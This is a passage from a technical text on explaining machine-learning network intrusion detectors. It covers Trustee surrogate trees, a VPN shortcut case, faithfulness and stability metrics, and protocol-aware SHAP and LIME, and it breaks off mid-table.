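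*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts how Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a program can convert any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Even the smallest such tree can be enormous. Suppose each tree in a forest makes one yes/no test, each on a different feature, and the majority decides. A path in the equivalent single tree can end only when one side has a majority, and many different sequences of test results lead to one. The single tree needs 6 leaves for a forest of 3 trees, 924 for 11 and 705,432 for 21.

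A neural network has no decision paths to extract. For both forests and networks, the usual solution is to train a small surrogate tree that gives the same output as the detector most of the time. The tree's measured fidelity depends on the inputs used to compare them.

### How Trustee extracts a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed Trustee, a program that extracts a surrogate tree from any detector that returns verdicts for given inputs. They found that earlier methods tended to produce either small trees with low fidelity or faithful trees too large to read. Trustee aims for high fidelity first and reduces the size afterwards. It works as follows:

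1. Trustee runs the detector on a dataset, preferably the detector's own training data, and uses the verdicts as labels in place of the original ones.
2. It draws a random sample of size M, splits the sample into a training part and a test part, and trains a tree on the training part.
3. It finds the flows in the test part on which the tree and the detector disagree. It adds these flows to the pool again, labelled with the detector's verdicts, so later samples are more likely to include them.
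4. After N rounds of steps 2 and 3, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. It prunes this tree to its top k branches, meaning the k complete paths that classify the most flows.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has S pruned trees. It then compares them in pairs and outputs the tree that agrees most with the others on average.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with S = 10, N = 50, M = 30% of the dataset and k = 10. With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees, prunes 10 of them and outputs one.

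For detectors that output classes, Trustee measures fidelity with the F1 score. This score normally combines precision, the share of flagged flows that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a measure of fidelity, F1 compares the tree's predictions with the detector's instead of with the true labels. A tree that copies the detector's mistakes therefore scores higher than one that corrects them, which is appropriate because the tree is meant to explain the detector. For detectors that output a number, such as an anomaly score, Trustee uses R², the share of the variation in that number that the tree reproduces.

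Step 2 uses random samples to limit overfitting. A tree trained on all the data with no size limit could match every verdict, but many of its tests would reflect quirks of individual flows. Adding the errors back in step 3 helps mainly with complicated detectors. In one case, where trees grew to as many as 1,491 nodes, this step made them about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%. It was unnecessary where the trees were already small.

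Jacobs and colleagues added step 6 in response to an experiment on stability. They ran Trustee 50 times on the same detector with S = 1, so each run produced a single tree with nothing to compare it to. Most of the trees agreed closely with one another, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of flows on average. Anyone who had extracted a single tree could have ended up with one of these.

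Choosing the most typical of ten trees makes that outcome less likely, but agreement between trees here means only that they give the same verdicts. The tree that tests the byte count first and the tree that tests the port first agree on every flow, yet they give different paths for the same alert. Ten trees can also agree because they all use the same misleading test, for example if one feature happens to separate the classes in the dataset especially well.

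### What pruning hides

Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree with 899 nodes from one random forest and then reduced it to three branches. They argue that the smallest branches often reflect overfitting, and that a few large branches are usually enough to reveal a flaw. If one implausible test catches nearly every flow of some attack type, the detector may be flawed even if the pruned tree has poor fidelity overall. This supports pruning when the aim is to find flaws, but a pruned tree does not fully describe the detector.

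Ranking branches by the number of flows favours common traffic. In one test split of CIC-IDS-2017, Jacobs and colleagues found as few as three flows of one attack type. The branch for such an attack cannot reach the top ten unless someone balances the classes first, as Jacobs and colleagues did for that detector. However, a branch that covers a tenth of the balanced data may cover almost no traffic on a real network.

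If the top ten branches cover 99% of a million flows, the other 10,000 follow rules that the reader never sees, possibly including the conditions under which the detector misses an attack. The fidelity score may drop only slightly when these rules are left out. For the anomaly detector Kitsune, pruning the tree to three branches lowered fidelity from 0.99 to 0.94.

A user who wants more detail can rerun Trustee with a larger k, but because the samples are random, the second run will usually produce a different tree instead of a longer version of the first. Saving the unpruned tree avoids this problem.

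### A three-test tree for VPN traffic

One of Jacobs and colleagues' cases is a good test of what a surrogate can show because it needed no pruning. Other researchers had trained a neural network to distinguish VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic, and had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for both classes. The network's input was the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, arranged like a 28 × 28 image, with each byte as a feature.

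Trustee extracted a tree with three tests. The first is whether byte 49 is at most 17. If it is, as in a third of the sessions, the verdict is usually VPN, and a test on byte 43 picks out the exceptions. If byte 49 is above 17, the verdict is usually non-VPN, and a test on byte 47 picks out the exceptions. Each set of exceptions makes up about 1% of the sessions. On the test data, the tree reproduced the network's verdicts perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.

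The differences in these bytes come from how the traffic was recorded, not from encryption or tunnels. Recordings of non-VPN traffic always include an Ethernet header, which carries the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving devices on the local network. About 90% of the VPN recordings lack this header, so from byte 40 onwards the same position holds different information in the two classes. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 is the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In non-VPN sessions, it is the fourth byte of the sender's hardware address, which can be anything from 0 to 255 and is usually above 17. Two of the machines that produced non-VPN traffic have a lower value there, so the tree needs another test on that side.

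The tree thus revealed a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in this dataset but has no lasting link to VPN traffic. To check whether the network used the same three bytes, Jacobs and colleagues changed bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN sessions to values from randomly chosen non-VPN sessions. If the network had decided the way the tree does, it would have labelled all the altered sessions as non-VPN. Instead, its scores did not change. They then altered longer stretches of bytes:

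| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Altering the first 128 bytes, about 16% of the input, cut the F1 score to 0.398. Average recall fell to 0.555, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two classes. The network therefore did use header bytes as shortcuts, as the tree indicated, but the tree did not correctly identify which ones it depended on.

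Jacobs and colleagues describe the network as finding alternative shortcuts after each change. Since they changed only the validation data, the network must have learned to use the other bytes during its original training. Many bytes can distinguish VPN from non-VPN traffic, because a missing header shifts everything after it. Even the start of the recording file differs. In the two sessions that Jacobs and colleagues print, byte 23 is 1 for the non-VPN session and 101 for the VPN session, which are the file format's codes for packets with and without an Ethernet header.

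If a tree can already separate the classes with byte 49, testing byte 23 as well adds nothing, so the tree leaves it out. A neural network, by contrast, can spread its weights over dozens of bytes that carry the same information, so replacing three of them makes little difference.

The large drop in the last row may have a second cause. Changing 128 bytes at once can produce sessions unlike anything in the training data, and the network might misclassify some of them for that reason alone. This does not affect the result for the three bytes, where the tree predicted a collapse but the network's scores stayed the same.

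### What fidelity does and does not establish

Fidelity measures how often a surrogate agrees with the detector on test data, and the two can agree while following different decision paths. Suppose two features always have the same value in a dataset. A detector that uses only one of them and a surrogate that uses only the other can agree on every flow. Their outputs can differ only when someone changes one feature without the other, or deploys the detector on a network where the two features differ.

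If a tree and a detector agree on 1,000 randomly chosen flows, they are unlikely to disagree on more than 0.3% of flows from the same source, since a disagreement rate that high would produce a perfect match only about 5% of the time. This calculation does not apply to flows from elsewhere, and a larger test set from the same source would not change that. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the related point that the same surrogate can receive different fidelity scores depending on which inputs are used to evaluate it.

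High fidelity is also easy to reach when the detector is accurate. If a detector and a tree each classify 99% of the test flows correctly, they can disagree on at most 2% of them, even if the tree learned only from the original labels. When Jacobs and colleagues had Trustee select trees by accuracy instead of fidelity, the change made no significant difference, because the detectors they studied were almost always right.

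Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from high fidelity. Alzubi and Stahl trained a surrogate tree on their random forest's outputs, and it matched more than 99% of the forest's verdicts on both CIC-IDS-2017 and NSL-KDD. They conclude that the tree preserves the forest's main decision rules and feature splits. But about 80% of the flows in their cleaned version of CIC-IDS-2017 are normal, so a surrogate that labelled every flow normal would already match an accurate detector on about 80% of them. The tree does much better, which is good evidence that it predicts the forest's verdicts. Testing whether the forest depends on the same features would require an experiment like the one with the altered bytes.

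A surrogate that disagrees with a detector on only a few flows can still miss important attacks. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied neural networks that predict numbers and found that surrogates could have high fidelity yet lose the network's accuracy advantage over simpler models. Some surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The datasets were unrelated to network security, but the same could happen with a detector. If 100 of 10,000 flows are rare attacks that only a complicated model can catch, a surrogate can miss all of them and still agree with the detector on 99% of flows.

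It therefore helps to report fidelity for each path as well as for the whole tree. State and colleagues define a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the detector gives the same verdict as the tree for inputs that reach that leaf. An analyst who receives a path with a leaf fidelity of 70% knows to be careful with it, even if the whole tree reaches 99%. However, the VPN tree would have passed this check too, since it matched the network on every test session.

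A tree exactly equivalent to the detector would rule out such surprises, because it would respond to altered inputs as the detector does. It still would not show the order of the detector's steps. The byte-first and port-first trees give the same verdict for every possible flow, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Such experiments can show which features change the verdict, and that was enough to expose the error in the VPN tree.

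## Measuring whether an explanation matches the detector

A surrogate tree makes predictions that can be compared directly with the detector's. A feature attribution is only a list of scores, so testing it means changing the input, rerunning the detector and checking whether the output changes as the scores imply. Researchers have proposed many such tests, but these often give conflicting results for the same explanation, partly because they check different claims about the detector.

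### Comparing attributions with changes in the score

The faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), checks whether features with high attributions also have large effects. Software picks a random set B containing a fixed number of features, replaces their values with baseline values and records how far the detector's score falls. After repeating this for many sets, it computes

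faithfulness = corr( Σ φ(i) for i in B, f(x) − f(x_B) )

Here φ(i) is the attribution of feature i, f(x) is the score of the original flow, and x_B is the flow with the features in B replaced. A correlation near 1 means that the attributions are roughly proportional to the features' effects on this flow. They may still be the wrong size, since doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged.

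The result also depends on the baseline. In the earlier two-feature example, comparing the flow with ordinary SSH traffic gave port 22 an attribution of zero. If the test replaces port 22 with another port, the detector's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This drop counts against the attribution, even though the attribution was correct for its own baseline. The test therefore favours explanation methods that share its baseline.

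The monotonicity test checks how the explanation ranks the features. Starting from the baseline, it restores the flow's own values one feature at a time, from least to most important. The explanation passes if the detector's score never falls. A pass is weak evidence when every feature in the flow pushes the score up, because the score then rises in any order.

Neither test has a natural pass mark. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a rank-based faithfulness score on two datasets unrelated to networks. SHAP scored 0.63 on house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, while random attributions scored about zero. With a pass mark of 0.5, SHAP would pass on house prices and fail on wine quality. Scoring random attributions on the same flows at least shows whether an explanation does better than chance.

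### Removing features, with and without retraining

A simpler test removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the detector's score falls. The reverse test keeps only those features and checks whether the score stays high. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

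Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to any flow with many unanswered SYN packets or very short gaps between packets, and 0.1 to all others. A flood has both signs, but an explanation names only the SYN packets. If we keep that feature and remove the other, the score stays at 0.9, so the explanation gets the best possible result on a test of whether the feature it names is enough to cause the alert. If we remove only the named feature, the score also stays at 0.9, so the explanation gets the worst possible result on a test of whether the alert depends on that feature.

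Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is correct in general, and that the choice between them must be justified by how people will use the explanation. An analyst who wants to know whether an alert is well founded may need only one sufficient sign, but a designer who wants to know what would make the detector miss the flood needs both.

Removing a feature can also mislead because testers often do it by substituting the feature's average. For example, if every packet in a flood is 60 bytes long and the average for mean packet length is 400 bytes, the altered flow has a mean packet length greater than its maximum. The detector was not trained on such flows, so its score could be almost anything. A sharp fall in the score may only reflect the impossible input, yet it makes the removed feature look important. El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a faithfulness score computed this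 way evaluates the replacement procedure along with the explanation.

Redundant features cause the opposite error. A detector can use a feature and still give the same score without it, because other features carry the same information. This happened when Jacobs and colleagues altered three bytes in the VPN sessions.

ROAR, a procedure that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by retraining it. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. A drop shows that the deleted features held information that the others lacked. If accuracy doesn't fall, the remaining features also held the information, but the original detector may not have used them, since the new model may have learned to use features that the old one ignored.

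*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) describes an XGBoost detector of attacks on Internet-of-Things devices. XGBoost's built-in importance measure was heavily concentrated on a feature called Number, which had a median of 10 in normal records and 100 in attacks. Retraining without Number lowered the F1 score only from 0.985597 to 0.985574, so the other 38 features could replace it almost completely. The original detector may still have relied on Number, and could fail on a network where Number takes different values. A designer would have reason to check whether such round medians come from the way the dataset was put together.

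### Repeatability, stability and length

For methods that sample at random, such as LIME, the usual check on repeatability is the overlap of the top features, or Jaccard index: the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list. Suppose two runs on the same flow give these top five features:

| Rank | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destination port | Forward packets |
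| 2 | Forward packets | Destination port |
| 3 | Duration | Forward bytes |
| 4 | SYN count | Duration |
| 5 | Mean packet length | ACK count |

The lists share three of the seven distinct features they contain, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Order within the lists doesn't matter. If they shared four features, the overlap would be 4/6, or 0.67. Two random lists of five from 39 features would overlap by about 0.08 on average.

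In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on NSL-KDD, the overlap between repeated LIME explanations ranged from 0.15 to 0.23, depending on the detector, so an analyst who reran LIME would have seen mostly different features. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all scored 1.0 because they involved no randomness once their settings were fixed. A program that printed the same five features for every flow would also score 1.0, so a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the detector.

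Stability tests change the input slightly and check how much the explanation changes. One common measure, max sensitivity, is the largest distance between the attributions for a flow and those for any nearby flow with the same verdict:

max sensitivity = max D( φ(x), φ(z) ), for z within a radius r of x

Lower values mean greater stability, but the most stable explanation is not always the most faithful. If a detector tests whether the mean packet length exceeds 860 bytes, an increase from 859 to 861 can alter how it reaches its verdict without altering the verdict itself. A faithful explanation should then change too.

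Short explanations are easier to read. El-Mahmoud and colleagues define sparsity as the share of attributions whose size is below a threshold. Another measure, complexity, is the entropy of the attributions:

complexity = −Σ p(i) log p(i), with p(i) = |φ(i)| / Σ |φ(j)|

It is zero when one feature gets all the credit and highest when all features get equal credit. An explanation that gives all the credit to one wrong feature would score well on both measures.

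### Four explanation methods on alerts from a university

The security centre at Tallinn University of Technology supplied the data for *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*. Over 60 days in early 2022, a signature-based system raised alerts on the university's network, and people labelled groups of these alerts as important or irrelevant. The study trained a neural network on 16,000 groups, and it classified 3,985 of another 4,000 correctly. Four methods then explained its decisions on 2,000 of them:

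| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Alerts passing monotonicity | Max sensitivity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.36 | 3.03 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.02 | 2.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.18 | 2.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.0008 | 2.26 |

The study recommends DeepLIFT, which came first on everything except complexity. Statistical tests confirmed that the differences between methods were too large to be chance. But Integrated Gradients came last on faithfulness correlation and second on monotonicity, and both are supposed to measure faithfulness. Its faithfulness correlation had a standard deviation of 0.38, more than twice its mean, so the correlation was probably negative for many alerts.

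The gap between DeepLIFT (0.76) and SHAP (0.40) is odd because the two methods share most of their calculation in this study. If DeepLIFT's baseline was closer to the one in the test, that alone could explain much of the gap. The sensitivity scores also need care because the study's formula measures the distance between two sets of attributions without adjusting for their size. A method that produces smaller attributions therefore gets a better score, and an explanation of all zeros would get a perfect one.

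The study's "reliability" scores measure plausibility. On average, DeepLIFT's top five features included 3.4 of the five that security staff had chosen, and Integrated Gradients' top five included 1.7. A second score is the share of the total attribution that goes to the staff's five features. DeepLIFT averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25. This average means little because positive and negative attributions can cancel out, and dividing by a total close to zero gives enormous values.

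DeepLIFT did not keep its lead on other data. On the four public datasets in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, with standard settings and a neural network as the detector, SHAP had the highest average faithfulness (0.63), followed by Integrated Gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (0.51) and LIME (0.28). The audit used a different version of the faithfulness test, which may explain part of the change. Anyone choosing a method should therefore test it on their own detector instead of adopting the top-ranked method from a published comparison.

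### Computing cost and stability on Internet-of-Things traffic

Computing time varies widely between methods and between detectors. For a neural network, El-Mahmoud and colleagues report average times per explanation of 0.01 milliseconds for DeepLIFT, 0.7 for Integrated Gradients, 65 for SHAP and 92 for LIME. For XGBoost, SHAP took 0.1 milliseconds and LIME 123. They do not report the hardware, so these figures are useful only for comparison with each other.

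Tolay examined cost in more detail on CICIoT2023, a dataset from a testbed of 105 devices with 33 types of attack. More than half of its 46.8 million records were exact duplicates. Tolay removed these so that no record could appear in both the training and the test data, then trained three kinds of tree-based detector on the same five million records. All three had F1 scores above 0.98. Tolay timed TreeSHAP on 5,000 records and measured stability on 100 others, half of them attacks:

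| Detector | Time to classify 5,000 records | Time to explain them | Average top-5 overlap | Average change in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.025 s | 700.8 s | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Explaining the random forest took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost, although the forest had half as many trees. Its trees could be 20 levels deep, compared with eight for XGBoost, and TreeSHAP slows down sharply as trees get deeper. The ratio of explanation time to classification time is less useful. It was about 13,000 for the single tree and 358 for XGBoost, mainly because the single tree classifies so fast.

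For the stability test, Tolay made small changes to nine continuous features, such as packet size and rate. The typical change was 1% of the feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay kept only changes that left the verdict the same and moved the attack probability by no more than 0.05. Tolay also held flags and protocols fixed, which avoids some impossible inputs but doesn't test how sensitive the explanations are to those features.

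XGBoost's median top-5 overlap was 0.67, so one of the five features typically changed. Its attributions as a whole still pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997. Either figure alone would make the explanations look unstable or nearly perfect. Explanations also changed more for attacks than for normal records, by an average of 0.28 versus 0.05 for the single tree. Analysts mostly read explanations of alerts, so an average over all traffic can overstate the stability they see.

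Tolay also looked for ways to explain fewer records. At the measured speed, explaining all 3.1 million test records would take about 120 hours for the random forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. Explaining only the alerts would halve the work if half of the records were attacks, but it would leave out every missed attack, because the detector labels those as normal. Tolay's solution also explains records labelled normal if their attack probability exceeds a low threshold. A threshold that covered about 95% of missed attacks saved 15% to 23% of the work on balanced data, but less than 3% on the original test data, where 95% of records were attacks.

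Most real networks carry far more normal traffic than that. Tolay's figures imply that the threshold for XGBoost selects about 53% of normal records, so the saving would be at most about 47% even on a network with almost no attacks. Tolay uses "utility" to mean this kind of coverage and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

### Four deep-learning detectors that were hard to explain

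Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art ... Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried to explain four published anomaly detectors: Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD. All of them use autoencoders, and HELAD adds a second network that learns from sequences. Kumar and Thing extracted surrogate trees with Trustee, using a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices, and CIC-IDS-2017. They measured fidelity with

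R² = 1 − Σ (detector's output − tree's output)² / Σ (detector's output − average output)²

A fidelity of 1 means that the tree matches the detector's output exactly, 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the detector's average output, and a negative value means that it does worse.

| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, top 10 branches | CIC-IDS-2017, full tree | CIC-IDS-2017, top 10 branches |
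|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| HorusEye | −1.37 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.02 |
| ENIDrift | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| HELAD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only Kitsune had a readable tree with reasonable fidelity on both datasets. Pruning reduced its Mirai tree from 133,377 nodes to 37. Even Kitsune's full Mirai tree had fidelity far below the 0.99 that Jacobs and colleagues had reported with the same extraction program. For HorusEye and ENIDrift, pruning reduced each Mirai tree to a single node with no tests.

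Kumar and Thing advise against relying on a tree whose fidelity is below some minimum. But they still list the three main features in HorusEye's tree and describe how it recognises attacks, even though the tree does not imitate HorusEye.

They also checked whether the trees agreed with SHAP. For the packets that follow one path through a tree, the agreement score is the share of that path's features that SHAP also ranks among the most important. The reported averages over three paths were 0.38 for HorusEye, 0.17 for Kitsune and zero for ENIDrift. The Kitsune average appears to be a mistake, because its three scores were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.37. HorusEye had the highest score but its tree had the worst fidelity, so the score is not evidence that either explanation is right.

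Many of the other tests never ran. SHAP took about 626 seconds to explain 1,000 packets for Kitsune. For HELAD, a first attempt with 200,000 packets required 335 GiB of memory, and Kumar and Thing gave up on a smaller attempt because training took too long. LIME needs class probabilities, which none of the detectors provided. Three software packages for measuring faithfulness and stability did not support the detectors. Although the formulas for these measures are general, applying them to a published detector can require a lot of programming.

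### One trust score or several measures

In 2024, Arreche and colleagues used their E-XAI framework to evaluate SHAP and LIME on three network datasets. Tolay lists the framework's six criteria as descriptive accuracy, sparsity, stability, efficiency, robustness and completeness. Descriptive accuracy is a removal test without retraining, and completeness is whether the method gives a usable explanation for every input. Choosing between methods can be difficult with six results for each method and detector, so some researchers combine the results into one score.

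Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score:

trust = α × robustness + β × fidelity, with α + β = 1

Robustness measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and fidelity is measured with a removal test. Combining them into one weighted score makes it easy to rank many pairings of model and explanation method, and a team has to state its priorities to set the weights. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving more weight to robustness when the readers are not technical, and more to fidelity when a regulator needs an accurate account of the model. Kumar and Thing suggest a similar weighted sum of detection performance and surrogate fidelity for choosing a detector.

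The main objection is that a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. In Ralinirina and colleagues' own tests, on food-security data from Madagascar, XGBoost with SHAP had a Trust Score of 0.80 and a neural network with LIME had 0.81. Despite these similar scores, the XGBoost explanations had a robustness of 0.98 and a fidelity of 0.62, while the neural network's had a robustness of 0.74 and a fidelity of about 0.88. The XGBoost fidelity was 0.62 whether the test masked three features or 82 of the 83, so it could not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence and advise caution with the Trust Score in such cases.

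A combined score can also hide a mistake in one of its parts. For the k highest-ranked features, Ralinirina and colleagues define fidelity as

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|

They interpret a fidelity near 1 as a sign that the features matter to the model, but the formula gives 1 when removing the features changes nothing. Their results fit the formula, since fidelity generally falls as they mask more features. The Trust Score is therefore higher for explanations that highlight features the model barely uses, which is hard to notice from the final number.

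El-Mahmoud and colleagues instead report six results separately: faithfulness, repeatability, stability under attack, agreement between methods, usefulness for choosing features, and time. They call this profile "noncompensatory" because a strong result in one area cannot make up for a weak one in another. The drawback is that someone still has to set a minimum for each measure, preferably before seeing the results. Separate minimums are the safer way to decide whether to accept an explanation. A weighted score can then help to choose among the explanations that meet them all.

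### A minimum sequence of tests

Someone who has to accept or reject an explanation can start with the cheapest tests and stop at the first clear failure:

1. **Check the arithmetic.** SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions should add up to the difference between the detector's output and the baseline output. The check has to use the right scale. Tolay first tried it on XGBoost's probabilities, which was invalid because TreeSHAP had explained the log-odds. On the log-odds scale, the largest error was about 0.000004. For a surrogate tree, check fidelity on new flows instead, and reject the tree if fidelity is near zero.
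2. **Repeat the explanation.** Use different random seeds and different samples of baseline flows, and compare the top five features. If most of them change, the list is not fit to act on.
3. **Change the flow slightly.** Keep the verdict and the score nearly constant, and report both the overlap of the top features and the change in the attributions. Test attacks separately from normal traffic.
4. **Replace the top features.** Take the new values from real normal flows, and replace related features together, such as all the packet-length statistics. Compare the fall in the score with the fall after replacing randomly chosen features. If the two are similar, the explanation has not identified what matters, or other features carry the same information.
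5. **Change the traffic itself.** Turn the explanation into a prediction, alter the packets accordingly, export the features again and run the detector. If packet rate supposedly causes the alert, slowing the attack down should lower the score. Altering something that the explanation treats as irrelevant should leave the score about the same.

The last test avoids impossible combinations of features because the exporter computes every feature from actual packets. It can still miss a feature the detector uses if other features carry the same information, so if the score doesn't change, a second test should change several suspected features at once. The altered traffic must also still be a real attack, because otherwise a lower score might be correct.

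Kumar and Thing applied a test of this kind to their detectors, using versions of the Mirai recording in which the malicious packets arrive more slowly. Jacobs and colleagues had already found that this change lowered Kitsune's anomaly scores to the level of normal traffic. HorusEye's scores fell less, and ENIDrift's showed no clear pattern. HELAD's scores hardly changed, which suggests that it does not depend much on packet rate. The test needs only altered traffic and the detector's scores, so it could be run on HELAD even though neither Trustee nor SHAP had produced a usable explanation of that detector.

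## Impossible traffic, correlated features and conflicting attributions

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP alter the detector's input rows directly, without changing the underlying packets. Explaining one alert may require thousands of altered rows, many of which can describe flows that no network could carry. The explanation depends on the detector's scores for all of these rows, including the impossible ones. Altering the packets and exporting the features again produces only rows that could come from real traffic.

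### Rows that no flow could produce

Suppose an alert concerns a flow whose packets are all 1,000 bytes long, so its minimum, mean and maximum packet lengths are all 1,000. The baseline is a normal flow with a minimum of 40, a mean of 300 and a maximum of 900. SHAP mixes values from the two flows. If it keeps the alert's minimum and takes the other two values from the baseline, the shortest packet is 1,000 bytes long but the average length is 300. Four of the six possible mixtures describe traffic that cannot exist, because the minimum exceeds the mean or the mean exceeds the maximum.

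SHAP can also produce a UDP flow with TCP flags by keeping the flags of a TCP flow and taking the protocol from a UDP flow. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a similar example from census data, in which the marital status "never married" is combined with the relationship "husband". LIME can also create such rows when it alters features separately.

Other rows are possible but unlike anything in the training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs that SHAP uses for a model with two correlated features. Some of these inputs lie well outside the training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

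### Two detectors that agree on all possible traffic

Consider two detectors that see only two yes/no features. T is whether the flow uses TCP, and Y is whether it contains a SYN packet. A TCP flow can lack a SYN packet if the recording began after the connection opened, but a flow that does not use TCP cannot have one. The detectors give these attack scores:

| Flow | Possible? | First detector | Second detector |
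|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TCP, no SYN packet | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| TCP with a SYN packet | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SYN packet without TCP | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two detectors could be small decision trees. The first tests the protocol and checks for a SYN packet only in TCP flows. The second checks for a SYN packet first and tests the protocol only if there is none. Both fit any training data equally well, and no test on real traffic can distinguish them.

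An alert comes in for a flow with both features, and SHAP compares it with a flow that has neither. If SHAP switches on T first, T adds 0.1 and Y then adds 0.7, whichever detector it explains. If it switches on Y first, it has to score a SYN packet without TCP. With the first detector, Y then adds nothing and T adds 0.8. With the second, Y adds 0.8 and T adds nothing. The table shows the averages over both orders, along with the LIME coefficients for the copy weights used in the earlier LIME example (1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4):

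| Detector | SHAP, T | SHAP, Y | LIME, T | LIME, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

An analyst would conclude that the protocol was the main reason for the first detector's alert and almost irrelevant to the second's. Both attributions are calculated correctly, but they differ only because of a flow that cannot occur in real traffic.

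Using a TCP flow with no SYN packet as the SHAP baseline avoids the problem here. The protocol never changes, so SHAP assigns 0 to T and 0.7 to Y for both detectors. However, this comparison cannot show how much the protocol matters.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) demonstrates the same effect with continuous features. It uses two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output is the first feature. A second model differs from this one only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Both models had zero test error. Interventional SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, nevertheless ranked the second feature above the first in the second model for more than half of 500 data points.

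People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### An audit with protocol rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues used their audit to test what happens when explanation methods have to respect the rules of network traffic. They declared four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed values | Durations and packet counts are not negative |
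| Order | Maximum packet length ≥ mean ≥ minimum |
| Protocol | TCP-only flags are zero in flows that do not use TCP |
| Arithmetic | A stored range equals the maximum minus the minimum |

Rule-valid inputs are rows that break none of the declared rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove an invariance theorem for any two detectors that respond identically to every rule-valid input. An explanation method that queries only such inputs gives both detectors the same explanation, provided it makes the same random draws. The guarantee no longer holds if even one query outside the rule-valid set can change the explanation. Equal scores are not enough for methods that use gradients, because two networks can give every UDP flow the same score and still differ in how the score would change with the SYN count.

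The theorem guarantees consistency between detectors but not faithfulness. A program that printed the same five features for every alert would satisfy it too.

The experiments compared standard and protocol-aware versions of four explanation methods on four public datasets. LIME and SHAP explained a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explained only the neural network.

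Protocol-aware LIME draws a protocol at random from the training data. It then draws the other discrete features from training flows with that protocol and adds noise to the continuous ones. Before it queries the detector, it repairs the row, for example by restoring the order of minimum, mean and maximum and setting TCP flags to zero in UDP flows. Protocol-aware SHAP uses normal flows as its baseline, but only the Kernel SHAP version repairs the rows that mix values from the baseline and the explained flow. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use a training flow close to the detection threshold as their baseline instead of a row of zeros.

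For LIME, the audit gives both versions' repeatability, measured by the overlap of top features, and their faithfulness correlation in all 12 settings:

| Dataset | Detector | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, protocol-aware | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Neural network | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
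| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
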